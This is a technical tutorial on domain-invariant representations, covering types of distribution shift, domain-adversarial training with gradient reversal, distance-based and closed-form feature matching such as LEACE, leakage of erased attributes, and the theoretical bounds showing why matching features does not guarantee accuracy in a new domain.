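# Domain-invariant representations for generalising across users and deployment contexts

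## What is a domain-invariant representation?

A machine-learning model's representation is the set of internal features it computes from its input. The representation is domain-invariant if those features have the same statistical distribution whichever source the input came from. Researchers train a model to produce such features when they have labelled data from some users, hospitals or raters and want the model to work for others.

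Spam filtering is the standard example. Suppose a filter learns from the mail of user A, an architect, who has marked every message as spam or good. User B, a lawyer, then starts using the same filter. The filter has learned that words like "façade" and "floor plan" indicate good mail, but B's good mail contains neither. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues) opens with a similar case and assumes that users generally agree on what is spam. In practice, users disagree about a fair share of real mail.

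### Domains and encoders

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution of inputs and labels. A's mailbox is one domain and B's is another; a hospital, a rater or a deployment setting can be one too. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, formally define a domain as a space of inputs, a space of labels and a probability distribution over them. The model trains on labelled data from the source domain and has to work in the target domain, where it has no such labels. In this literature, the task stays fixed and only the distribution changes. If A's filter had to catch hoaxes instead of spam, that would be a new task, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) classifies separately, as inductive transfer learning.

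The designer's options depend heavily on how much target data is available. If B's inbox is available but unlabelled, the problem is domain adaptation, and training can use B's messages. If the filter has to ship before anyone has seen B's mail, the problem is domain generalisation, and training can use only the source domains, preferably several of them. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (2025) points out that, without target data, the designer has to assume that whatever stayed constant across the training domains will stay constant in the new one. Methods differ mainly in what they assume to be constant.

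An encoder is the part of the model that turns a message X into a list of numbers Z, called the representation. In a neural network, Z typically contains a few hundred numbers. A second part, the label predictor, predicts the message's label Y, "spam" or "good", from Z alone. The predictor therefore cannot use anything about the message that the encoder leaves out of Z, and the whole method relies on this.

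### How one user's data differs from another's

The joint distribution of messages X and labels Y factors as P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y). The standard terms for differences between domains are based on which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) differs between domains but the labelling rule P(Y|X) stays the same. The architect and the lawyer receive different mail, but they would give any particular message the same label. Bickel and Scheffer built a spam filter on this assumption in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples*. They took labelled mail from public archives, gave more weight to messages that resembled a user's unlabelled inbox, and tested the result on nine accounts. They scored filters by AUC, the probability that a filter ranks a random spam message above a random good one. When the inbox was large enough, weighting reduced the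 gap to a perfect AUC by 35 to 40% without using any labels from the user. That gap was already small, since the unweighted filter scored around 0.99 in the accounts they plot. The accounts were also partly artificial. Each combined good mail from one person or newsgroup with spam from a separate collection, so no message could be spam to one user and good to another, and the experiment could not test the assumption that users agree on labels.

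Label shift is a difference between domains in base rates, the share of inputs that carry each label. For example, half of A's mail might be spam, but only a fifth of B's. In the textbook version, P(Y) differs but P(X|Y) is the same, so spam looks alike in both mailboxes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives a medical example in which hospitals see a disease at different rates but its symptoms present identically. Kouw and Loog call this "prior shift" and show that it is simple to correct if the target's base rates are known, by weighting each training example by the ratio of its label's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source.

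Conditional shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. For example, two people receive the same advertisement from a shop, and one reads it while the other reports it as spam. Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, measured how common this is. Hotmail volunteers labelled messages from their own inboxes, and the researchers grouped near-identical messages to find groups on which recipients disagreed. Of roughly 2.7 million messages, 21.2% belonged to groups with any disagreement, including disagreement caused by labelling mistakes, and 8.1% belonged to groups where between 20% and 80% of the copies were labelled spam. When recipients disagree, no filter that gives identical messages identical labels can satisfy all of them, however good its features are.

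Unlabelled data does not help with this kind of shift, because B's inbox shows which messages B receives but not what B thinks of them. Kouw and Loog call this "concept shift" and conclude that adaptation is impossible without labelled examples from the target.

The term "conditional shift" is not always used in the same way. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, use it for a change in P(X|Y), which describes what spam looks like, rather than in P(Y|X), which describes what people call spam. If A's spam is all lottery scams and B's is all adverts for counterfeit watches, P(X|Y) differs between them, but they may still agree about every message, in which case P(Y|X) is the same. This report uses "conditional shift" for both kinds of change and gives the formula where the difference matters.

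Real domains usually mix the shifts, which are hard to separate even by design. The designers of *Ego4OOD* (2026), a benchmark of first-person video, chose activity categories to limit conditional shift, but when they held out one recording location for testing, its base rates differed as well. Most domain generalisation methods, and most benchmarks used to compare them, target covariate shift. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) concludes that robustness to changes in P(Y|X) remains largely untested. That may be tolerable for object recognition, since a cow on snow is still labelled a cow, but the gap is more serious when the domains are people, whose opinions can lead them to label the same input differently.

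### Two meanings of "invariant"

Marginal invariance requires the representation to have the same distribution in every domain:

P(Z | domain A) = P(Z | domain B)

Someone who saw only Z, and did not know whose message it was, could do no better than guess. Conditional invariance asks for the same thing separately within each label:

P(Z | Y = y, domain A) = P(Z | Y = y, domain B), for every label y

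Here the spam of both users has to look alike in Z, and so does their good mail, but the overall mixture may differ.

Conditional invariance implies marginal invariance when base rates are equal, but when they differ, a representation can easily have one without the other. Suppose users A and B each have 100 messages, of which 50 of A's and 20 of B's are spam, and Z is a single on/off feature. The table shows how many messages switch the feature on under each of two possible encoders.

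| | A: spam (of 50) | A: good (of 50) | A: all (of 100) | B: spam (of 20) | B: good (of 80) | B: all (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder 1 | 40 (80%) | 5 (10%) | 45 (45%) | 16 (80%) | 8 (10%) | 24 (24%) |
| Encoder 2 | 40 (80%) | 5 (10%) | 45 (45%) | 16 (80%) | 29 (36%) | 45 (45%) |

Encoder 1 has conditional invariance because the feature is on for 80% of spam and 10% of good mail, whoever the recipient is. It lacks marginal invariance because the feature is on for 45% of A's mail and 24% of B's, so an "on" is some evidence that the message was A's. Encoder 2 has marginal invariance, with the feature on for 45% of each user's mail, but it achieves this by switching the feature on for 21 more of B's good messages, which breaks conditional invariance. A filter that treats "on" as spam makes 12 mistakes on B's mail with Encoder 1 and 33 with Encoder 2. This is a small example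 of how marginal invariance can reduce accuracy when base rates differ.

The conflict is general. Let a and b be the two users' spam rates. If conditional invariance holds, then

P(Z = on | A) − P(Z = on | B) = (a − b) × [P(Z = on | spam) − P(Z = on | good)]

For Encoder 1, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which is the gap between 45% and 24%. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or the feature is on equally often for spam and good mail, which would make it useless for filtering. So with two labels and unequal base rates, a representation with both kinds of invariance carries no information about the label.

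In practice nobody can check that two distributions over hundreds of numbers are exactly equal. People can instead train a domain discriminator, a classifier trained to predict from Z which domain an input came from, and see whether it does better than chance. How strongly the result supports a claim of invariance depends on how good the discriminator is. Zhao and colleagues use a formal definition that is relative to a family of classifiers, under which a representation is invariant if no classifier in the family can distinguish the domains at all. Every representation meets this definition if the family contains only classifiers that always give the same answer, but if it contains every possible classifier, the distributions must match exactly.

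### Why remove domain information at all?

A model that minimises its average error will use whatever predicts the label in its training data, including patterns that hold only for the people in that data. If user A's colleagues all sign off with the name of A's firm, the firm's name is an excellent sign that a message to A is good mail. If there are several training users with different base rates, the model can take an even easier shortcut by working out whose message it is and leaning towards that user's usual label. Neither shortcut helps with mail from users outside the training data. If the features contain nothing that identifies a training user, the label predictor has to rely on what the users have in common. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) takes this idea from Ben-David and colleagues' theory, in which a representation is good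 for transfer if an algorithm cannot learn to identify an input's domain from it.

Identifying the user can also help. Chang and colleagues improved their spam filter by adding the recipient's identity as an input, which in effect gave each user a personal spam rate. At low false-alarm rates, the filter caught up to 40% more of the spam in disputed mail. The personal rates came from labels the same users had already provided, so this method does little for new users. The case for invariance is therefore strongest for people from whom the designer has no labels.

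Invariance is also easy to achieve if the representation doesn't have to be useful. If an encoder maps every message to the same number, Z is constant, so its distribution is identical for A and B, no discriminator can beat chance, and conditional invariance holds too. But the label predictor must then give every message the same answer, which is wrong half the time for A's mailbox. Zhao and colleagues use this constant encoder to show that invariance alone does not guarantee accuracy in the target domain. It is easy to construct domains where every predictor using this encoder is wrong at least half the time in the target, even though a good classifier of the original inputs exists.

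Ben-David and colleagues found something close to this with real data. They trained a program to label words by part of speech on 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and applied it to biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the two kinds of text were easy to tell apart (the reported separability score implies that a linear discriminator erred about 5% of the time), and the program mislabelled 25.3% of words in the abstracts. When they compressed the features at random, the discriminator's error rose to about 44%, close to the 50% of guessing, so the features had lost most of their information about the domain. They had also lost much of their information about grammar, and the program's error rose to 56.1%. A third representation described words by how often they occur alongside words common in both kinds of text. It made the domains about as hard to tell apart as the random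 one did, but the program's error fell to 21.6%. The exact rates don't mean much with so few training sentences, but the error with the random representation was more than twice the error with the third.

So training needs a second objective alongside invariance. The usual form is a sum:

total loss = label error on the source data + λ × (domain information in Z)

The invariance weight λ controls the trade-off between the two terms. At λ = 0, training is ordinary empirical risk minimisation, which minimises average error on the pooled training data. As λ grows, the encoder discards more features that help predict the label in order to remove information about the domain, and in the limit the constant encoder is optimal. Ganin and colleagues measure the domain information with a discriminator trained alongside the encoder, and use gradient reversal to penalise the encoder when the discriminator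 succeeds. λ is hard to choose because comparing target-domain error at different values requires target-domain labels, and the method is meant for cases where those labels are missing.

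## How does domain-adversarial training work?

Ganin and colleagues called their model a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) because its discriminator and encoder train against each other. The discriminator learns to tell A's messages from B's, while the encoder learns to produce a Z on which the discriminator does badly but the label predictor still does well.

Each training batch mixes labelled messages from A with unlabelled messages from B, in equal numbers in the image experiments. The label predictor trains only on the labelled messages. The discriminator trains on the whole batch, and it needs no manual labelling because the designer always knows whose mailbox a message came from.

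### The objective

Both classifiers output probabilities, and the loss of each on a message is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The training objective combines these losses, averaged over messages:

E = label loss on A − λ × (domain loss on A + domain loss on B)

Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and the label predictor to reduce E, and those of the discriminator to increase it. Because the discriminator's loss enters E with a minus sign, increasing E means reducing that loss. The goal is a saddle point, where E cannot be reduced by changing only the encoder's and label predictor's weights, or increased by changing only the discriminator's. If the encoder has removed all domain information, the discriminator's best possible output is 50% for every message, which gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per message.

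Write L_y for the label loss, L_d for the domain loss and μ for the learning rate, and let θ_f, θ_y and θ_d be the weights of the encoder, label predictor and discriminator. One training step is then:

- Encoder: θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_d/∂θ_f)
- Label predictor: θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_y/∂θ_y
- Discriminator: θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_d/∂θ_d

The last two lines are ordinary gradient descent, which trains each classifier to minimise its own loss. Only the encoder's line is unusual, because it updates the encoder to decrease the label loss and increase the domain loss. The objective is modelled on a theoretical bound on target error, which applies only if the discriminator can represent every decision boundary that the label predictor can.

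With more than two domains, the discriminator needs one output per domain. Deng, Ding and colleagues (2020) studied this version for domain generalisation in *Representation via Representations*, with hospitals as the motivating case. Their penalty is the sum, over the training domains, of the probability that the discriminator correctly identifies each one. With k domains, the sum is 1 if the features have the same distribution in every domain, and k if the discriminator never makes a mistake. They proved that the penalty converges to a limit as k grows if the domains are drawn at random from a finite set of distributions. The limit depends only on how well a discriminator can separate the distributions in that set. A finite set is a reasonable assumption for types of hospital, but it is harder to defend if every user is a separate domain.

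### Gradient reversal

Standard deep-learning software minimises a single loss by passing gradients backwards through the network, from the outputs to the encoder. The encoder's update doesn't fit this pattern because it needs the domain gradient with the opposite sign. Ganin and colleagues solved the problem with a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the discriminator and has no weights of its own. With λ folded into the layer, it works as follows:

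- Forward: R(z) = z
- Backward: dR/dz = −λI, where I is the identity matrix

On the forward pass, the layer sends Z to the discriminator unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the discriminator's gradient by −λ before sending it to the encoder. No real function has both properties, but the software only needs the two rules. Ordinary gradient descent on the sum of the two losses then carries out all three updates above, so a designer can add the method to almost any network with a few lines of code.

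A single update to an encoder with one weight, z = wx, shows the effect. The input is one spam message from A with x = 2, and w starts at 0.5, so z = 1. The label predictor computes the probability of spam as σ(vz), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and v = 1. The discriminator computes the probability that the message is from B as σ(uz), where u = −2.

The label predictor outputs 0.731 for spam. The gradient of its loss with respect to z is (0.731 − 1) × 1 = −0.269, so a larger z would make the message look more like spam. The discriminator outputs 0.119 for B, so it correctly assigns the message to A with fairly high confidence. The gradient of its loss with respect to z is (0.119 − 0) × (−2) = −0.238, so a larger z would also make the message look more like A's. Because z carries information about both the label and the domain, the encoder has to balance keeping the first against removing the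 second.

With λ = 0.5, the reversal layer turns −0.238 into +0.119. The encoder receives −0.269 + 0.119 = −0.150, and multiplying by x = 2 gives a gradient of −0.300 for w. At a learning rate of 0.1, w rises from 0.5 to 0.530. Meanwhile, v rises from 1 to 1.027 and u falls from −2 to −2.012, so both classifiers become slightly more confident. Other values of λ give different results for the encoder:

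| λ | Gradient reaching z | New encoder weight (old: 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.269 | 0.554 |
| 0.5 | −0.150 | 0.530 |
| 1 | −0.031 | 0.506 |
| 2 | +0.208 | 0.458 |

At λ = 2, the encoder starts to shrink a feature that was correctly identifying spam. A message from B has no label, so it would contribute only the reversed domain gradient, with no classification gradient to oppose it.

### Setting λ

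In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues raised λ from 0 towards 1 during training, according to

λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0.46 a tenth of the way through and 0.99 at the halfway point. An untrained discriminator produces mostly noise, and the slow start keeps that noise out of the encoder. The schedule applies only to the encoder. The formal derivation multiplies the discriminator's update by λ as well, but in these experiments the discriminator trained at full strength from the start. They did not tune the schedule.

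For smaller experiments they chose λ by reverse validation, which needs no target labels. In the spam example, the designer first trains a filter on A's labelled mail and B's unlabelled mail, and uses it to label B's messages. The designer then trains a second filter with B's machine-labelled mail as the source and A's mail, without its labels, as the target. The designer tests this second filter on messages that A has labelled, and keeps the λ that gives the lowest error. This check can miss errors that cancel out. If the first filter matched A's spam to B's good mail, the second may repeat the mismatch in reverse and still score well on A.

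### The original results

Ganin and colleagues first tested DANN on real data by predicting whether Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances gave more than three stars. Each of the twelve source–target pairs had 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. DANN beat an otherwise identical network on nine pairs, lost on two and tied on one. They report an 87% probability that DANN is the better method, but the gain was tiny. Average accuracy over the twelve pairs was 76.3% for DANN and 76.1% for the ordinary network.

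They then repeated the test on features from a denoising autoencoder, a model that learns to reconstruct reviews from corrupted copies. The averages rose to 81.3% with DANN and 80.3% without, so the new features improved the ordinary network by about four points and adversarial training added one more. Surprisingly, given the theory, accuracy in the new category rose even though the autoencoder's features made the product categories easier to tell apart than the raw words did.

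The gains on images were much larger. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, MNIST-M shows the same digits blended into colour photographs, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a network trained on labelled target data, as a rough upper limit.

| Source → target | Source data only | DANN | Trained on labelled target |
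|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

The method failed when MNIST was the source and SVHN the target. A network trained only on MNIST classified about 25% of the SVHN house numbers correctly, and adversarial training did not improve on that. Before adaptation, the features of the two sets of images overlapped a good deal in a network trained on SVHN but were well separated in one trained on MNIST. Ganin and colleagues think this probably explains why adaptation worked only from SVHN to MNIST. If so, the method would be least dependable when the new domain is very different from the old one, and designers would need it most in those cases.

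### Distances in place of a discriminator

A discriminator is one way to measure how much two feature distributions differ. Other methods compute a distance between the distributions, multiply it by λ, and add it to the label loss. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (Zhang and Gao, 2019), a survey of a decade of this work, treats feature matching and adversarial methods as separate families, although both are meant to make the source and target distributions more similar.

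Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are. It compares similarity within each domain to similarity across domains:

MMD² = E[k(z_A, z_A′)] + E[k(z_B, z_B′)] − 2E[k(z_A, z_B)]

Here z_A and z_A′ are the features of two random messages from A, and likewise for B. If k is the dot product, the expression is the squared distance between the two domains' average features. With a Gaussian kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2s²), MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. The result depends on the width s, which the designer has to choose.

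Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

CORAL = ‖C_A − C_B‖² / 4d²

where d is the number of features and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries of the matrix. It is cheap and has no kernel to choose, but it misses any difference that doesn't show up in the covariances.

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that someone would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. An equivalent definition is easier to use in training:

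W = max over f of E[f(z_A)] − E[f(z_B)], where f has slope at most 1 everywhere

In practice a second network learns f, so this method is also adversarial. The slope limit helps early in training. When two domains are far apart, a discriminator that separates them almost perfectly outputs probabilities very close to 0 and 1, where its gradient nearly vanishes. f still provides a useful gradient for training the encoder.

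These measures can disagree about whether two domains differ. Suppose Z is a single number. For A's messages it is −1 or 1, equally often. For B's it is 0 three-quarters of the time, and −2 or 2 an eighth of the time each. The two distributions don't overlap, so checking whether |Z| equals 1 identifies the user every time. But both have mean 0 and variance 1, so dot-product MMD and CORAL are both zero, and a logistic regression discriminator, once trained, would output a probability of 50% for every message. The Wasserstein distance is 1, and Gaussian MMD² with s = 1 is about 0.15.

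Ganin and colleagues compared DANN with two methods that match means, DDC and DAN (which matches them after a kernel transformation), on photographs of 31 kinds of office object. In the hardest of three transfers, from Amazon product pictures to webcam pictures, a network trained only on source data scored 64.2%, DDC 61.8%, DAN 68.5% and DANN 73.0%. In the other two transfers, both between two cameras, the network without adaptation already scored above 96% and the choice of method made little difference. These results are decent evidence for the discriminator, but they come from DANN's inventors and essentially from one pair of domains.

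None of these measures uses labels, so each can reach zero even when the representation matches A's spam to B's good mail. Discriminators that compare the domains within each label address this mismatch, but they need labels or guessed labels for the target domain.

### Erasing the domain with a formula

Training a discriminator is unnecessary if linear classifiers are the only concern. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that, under any convex loss, no linear classifier can predict a category better than a constant answer if and only if the average feature vector is the same in every category. For two users, the condition is E[Z | A] = E[Z | B], which is far weaker than marginal invariance. This is why logistic regression does no better than a constant prediction in the example with equal means.

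LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. It edits the features of a finished model so that the averages match, and changes them as little as possible on the way:

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − E[Z])

Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the overall mean and applies W, which rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P then keeps only the part that lies along the direction in which the rescaled features vary with the domain, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from z. With two domains, this removes only one direction out of several hundred, but it also removes any other information along that direction, including information about spam.

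An earlier method, RLACE, reaches nearly the same result adversarially. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game in which a linear predictor is trained to recover the concept and a linear map of limited rank is trained to prevent this. In Belrose and colleagues' tests, LEACE was about a hundred times faster than RLACE. LEACE is also closely related to steering, which changes a generative model's behaviour by editing its internal activations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering used to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE, for features that already have zero mean and unit variance and are uncorrelated.

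Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using features from the language model BERT to predict each person's profession. After they erased gender, logistic regression could no longer predict it better than chance, and accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also compared the shares of men and women whose profession the classifier got right, and the typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the erased features, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. About two-thirds of the improvement in fairness disappeared, even though the features still contained no linear information about gender.

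Later work changes what LEACE preserves or what it equalises. SPLINCE removes the same linear information but keeps the covariance between the features and the task label. He, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this cannot resolve the linear version of the conflict between marginal and conditional invariance. If the concept and the label are correlated, and the average features still differ between labels, then features with equal averages across concept groups overall must have unequal averages within at least one label. Their variant, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each label instead of overall.

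Their main example is 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so about 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. He and colleagues report that TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers lost under LEACE, and that leakage within each diagnosis stayed close to LEACE's level. Fitting TC-LEACE requires examples with both the concept and the label known. A designer could therefore use it across several labelled source domains, but not on B's unlabelled inbox, where ordinary LEACE would still work.

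### What a fooled discriminator leaves behind

A discriminator at chance level shows only that one classifier, at one point in training, could not predict the domain. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how well a different classifier could still predict demographic attributes after adversarial training. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, and used gradient reversal to remove information about the author's race, gender or age. They estimated race automatically from dialect and location. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

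During training the method appeared to work, with the discriminator's accuracy hovering around 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier, which they call an attacker, on its features. The attacker had the same architecture as the discriminator and used the same data. For sentiment and race, the discriminator had finished at 49.0%, but the attacker reached 56.0%. The same thing happened in every setting they tried:

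| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed a fair amount of information about race but very little about gender or age. The attacker for race was even more accurate, at 59.7%, on 166,000 tweets that were not in the encoder's training data.

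Elazar and Goldberg tried to stop the leak by making the adversarial training stronger. They used discriminators with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, values of λ up to 5, and several discriminators at once. Some settings helped, but none worked best in every case and none stopped the leak. On the sentiment task, five discriminators reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting race to 54.8%. With ten, the encoder could not learn the task, and λ = 5 reduced sentiment accuracy to 50%. The leak was also present in the encoder's own training tweets, where attackers trained and tested on those tweets still scored between 58% and 64%.

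They found the gap surprising and could explain it only in part. Tweets that nearly every attacker classified correctly contained rarer words than the others, which fits the idea that rare words receive too few updates for the encoder to neutralise them. The training procedure probably contributes as well. At each step, the encoder only has to fool the current discriminator, and it can do this by encoding domain information in a form the discriminator has not yet learned to detect. The discriminator then has to adapt while the encoder keeps changing, whereas an attacker trains against a frozen encoder and can train for as long as necessary.

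Closed-form erasure avoids training against a changing adversary, but other classifiers may still recover the erased information. He and colleagues note that a linear probe must score exactly at chance on the data used to fit LEACE, by construction, so this result is not evidence about new data or nonlinear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no edit can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying the features, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose. They also leave open whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to store the same information nonlinearly.

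Even a perfect discriminator would miss some domain information if it never saw the labels. Suppose half of all messages are spam and, independently, half belong to user A and the rest to user B. A feature switches on when exactly one of "this is spam" and "this is A's" is true. The feature is on half the time for both users, so no classifier can identify the user from it alone. But someone who also knows that a message is spam can identify the user with certainty. He and colleagues found milder versions of this in practice. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, all four image models they tested retained information about the erased attribute among images with the same label. On the X-rays, an attacker with only the erased features did worse at finding chest tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis, which would normally count as successful erasure. Among patients with the same diagnosis,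 however, the features still indicated who had a chest tube.

Some leftover domain information may be harmless if the goal is accuracy on a new user's mail, as the Amazon reviews suggest, and the right test is accuracy on that user's messages. The leak is more serious if someone needs to claim that a model cannot distinguish two groups or situations. Elazar and Goldberg recommend checking such a claim with a separately trained attacker, preferably on data not used to train the encoder. A failed attack is evidence only about the attackers someone has tried, so the check should include nonlinear ones and, where labels exist, a separate test within each label.

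## Does matching features guarantee accuracy in a new domain?

Matching features does not guarantee accuracy in a new domain. A model can match two users' features perfectly and classify all of user A's mail correctly, yet misclassify every message user B receives. People expected matching to work because of a theorem about classifiers trained in one domain and used in another. The theorem is correct, but it includes a quantity that adversarial training does not account for and can increase.

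### The bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the version on which much later work builds. Let h be any classifier from a fixed class, such as all linear classifiers, and let ε_A(h) and ε_B(h) be its error rates on A's and B's mail. Leaving aside sampling error,

ε_B(h) ≤ ε_A(h) + ½d + J

- ε_A(h) is the source error.
- d is the divergence between the domains. For every pair of classifiers in the class, compare how often the two disagree on A's mail with how often they disagree on B's. The largest gap is ½d.
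- J is the best joint error, the smallest value of ε_A(h*) + ε_B(h*) that any single classifier h* in the class can reach. The original papers write it as λ, which in this report is the invariance weight.

A numerical example shows why the bound holds. Suppose the filter h errs on 3% of A's mail. The best single filter for both users, h*, errs on 2% of A's mail and 4% of B's, so J is 6%. Whenever h and h* disagree about a message, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 3% + 2% = 5% of A's mail. If ½d is 10%, they disagree on at most 5% + 10% = 15% of B's. When h gets one of B's messages wrong, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so h errs on at most 4% + 15% = 19% of B's mail. The three terms of the bound, 3%, 10% and 6%, also add up to 19%.

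The divergence doesn't involve labels, so unlabelled mail is enough to estimate it. Suppose a discriminator can represent any region where two label classifiers disagree, and its lowest possible error on an equal mix of A's and B's mail is e. Then ½d = 1 − 2e, which is 0 if the discriminator can only guess and 1 if it makes no mistakes.

The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. The version for finite samples adds an allowance for sampling error. For linear classifiers on 200 features, with half a million unlabelled messages from each user and 95% confidence, this allowance alone is about 0.42. The divergence can also greatly overestimate the error in the new domain. In the part-of-speech experiment, ½d was about 0.9 with the original features, but the program mislabelled only about a quarter of the words in the new domain.

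The bound has mattered more as a guide to design. In their earlier paper, Ben-David and colleagues stated it for a fixed representation and assumed that J would be small for any reasonable one. A good representation would then have low source error and low divergence, and they suggested an algorithm that minimises a trade-off between the two. DANN does almost exactly this, using the discriminator's success to estimate the divergence. If J stays small, reducing the source error and the divergence should also reduce the target error.

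Phung, Le and colleagues, in *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources*, call DANN's use of the theory "not rigorous" because the bound, when applied to features, limits a loss defined on the features instead of the original inputs. With two labels and a predictor that outputs one or the other, the error rate is the same either way, so this objection is not very damaging, but the effect on J is more serious.

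### The quantity that training ignores

Leaving J out of the training objective does no harm when the representation is fixed, because J is then a constant, but adversarial training changes the representation. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) compares the classifiers that remain available after encoding with the full class that the network could represent. Any classifier of Z is also a classifier of the original messages, because one can encode a message and then classify the result. The reverse isn't true, because a classifier of Z can't use anything the encoder has discarded. Fixing the encoder therefore leaves a smaller class, in which the largest gap in disagreement can only stay the same or fall, and the best joint error can only stay the same or rise.

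Training can therefore reduce the divergence while J rises by more. The designer can't see J rise, because computing it requires B's labels. The constant encoder is an extreme case, but the designer would notice it because the source error rises too. A failure that leaves the source error at zero is harder to detect.

Zhao and colleagues constructed one. The input is a single number x. In the source domain, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 if x is above −1/2. In the target domain, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if x is below 3/2. A classifier that answers 1 whenever x is between −1/2 and 3/2 is always right in both domains, so J = 0 for any class that contains it. The encoder then shifts the domains onto each other:

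g(x) = x + 1 if x ≤ 0, and g(x) = x − 1 if x > 0

Now Z is uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains. Marginal invariance holds exactly, and no discriminator can beat chance. But the label is 1 above 1/2 in the source and 1 below 1/2 in the target. At every value of Z the two domains have opposite labels, so a classifier that is right in one is wrong in the other. Every classifier of Z therefore has

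ε_S + ε_T = 1

where S and T stand for source and target. A classifier with no errors in the source is wrong about everything in the target. The bound still holds, because J has risen from 0 to 1, but it no longer rules out any target error.

An encoder that reflects the target inputs instead of subtracting 1 from them, with g(x) = 2 − x for x > 0, would have worked. Z is still uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, but now the label is 1 in both when Z is above 1/2. The table shows four inputs under both encoders.

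| Domain | x | Label | Z with the shift | Z with the reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Source | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Target | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Target | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both encoders allow zero source error and a perfect match, so the training objective has the same value for each, whatever λ is. Only target labels could show which is better. Matching with the shift makes the predictions wrong for all target inputs, while the rule "answer 1 if x is above −1/2", learned from the source without matching, would be wrong for half of them. Half of the labels are 1 in both domains, so this failure is separate from the loss of accuracy that unequal base rates cause.

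### Comparing the labelling rules

Zhao and colleagues proposed another bound, which replaces J with the distance between the two domains' labelling rules. If f_S(x) and f_T(x) are the probabilities that x has label 1 in the source and the target, then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d′ + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}

Here d′ is a divergence similar to d, and E_S and E_T are averages over source and target inputs. For spam, the last term is the smaller of two error rates, that of B's rule on A's mail and that of A's rule on B's mail. After the shift in the counterexample, the two rules disagree at every value of Z, so the term is 1. It is also above zero for real users who disagree about the same advertisement, regardless of the encoder.

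The 2009 paper by Ben-David and colleagues already begins with a bound that has the same labelling term, but its divergence considers every possible difference between the two distributions, so nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples. They expected the labelling rules to differ little in practice and concentrated on the divergence. Zhao and colleagues kept the labelling term and combined it with a divergence that a designer can estimate.

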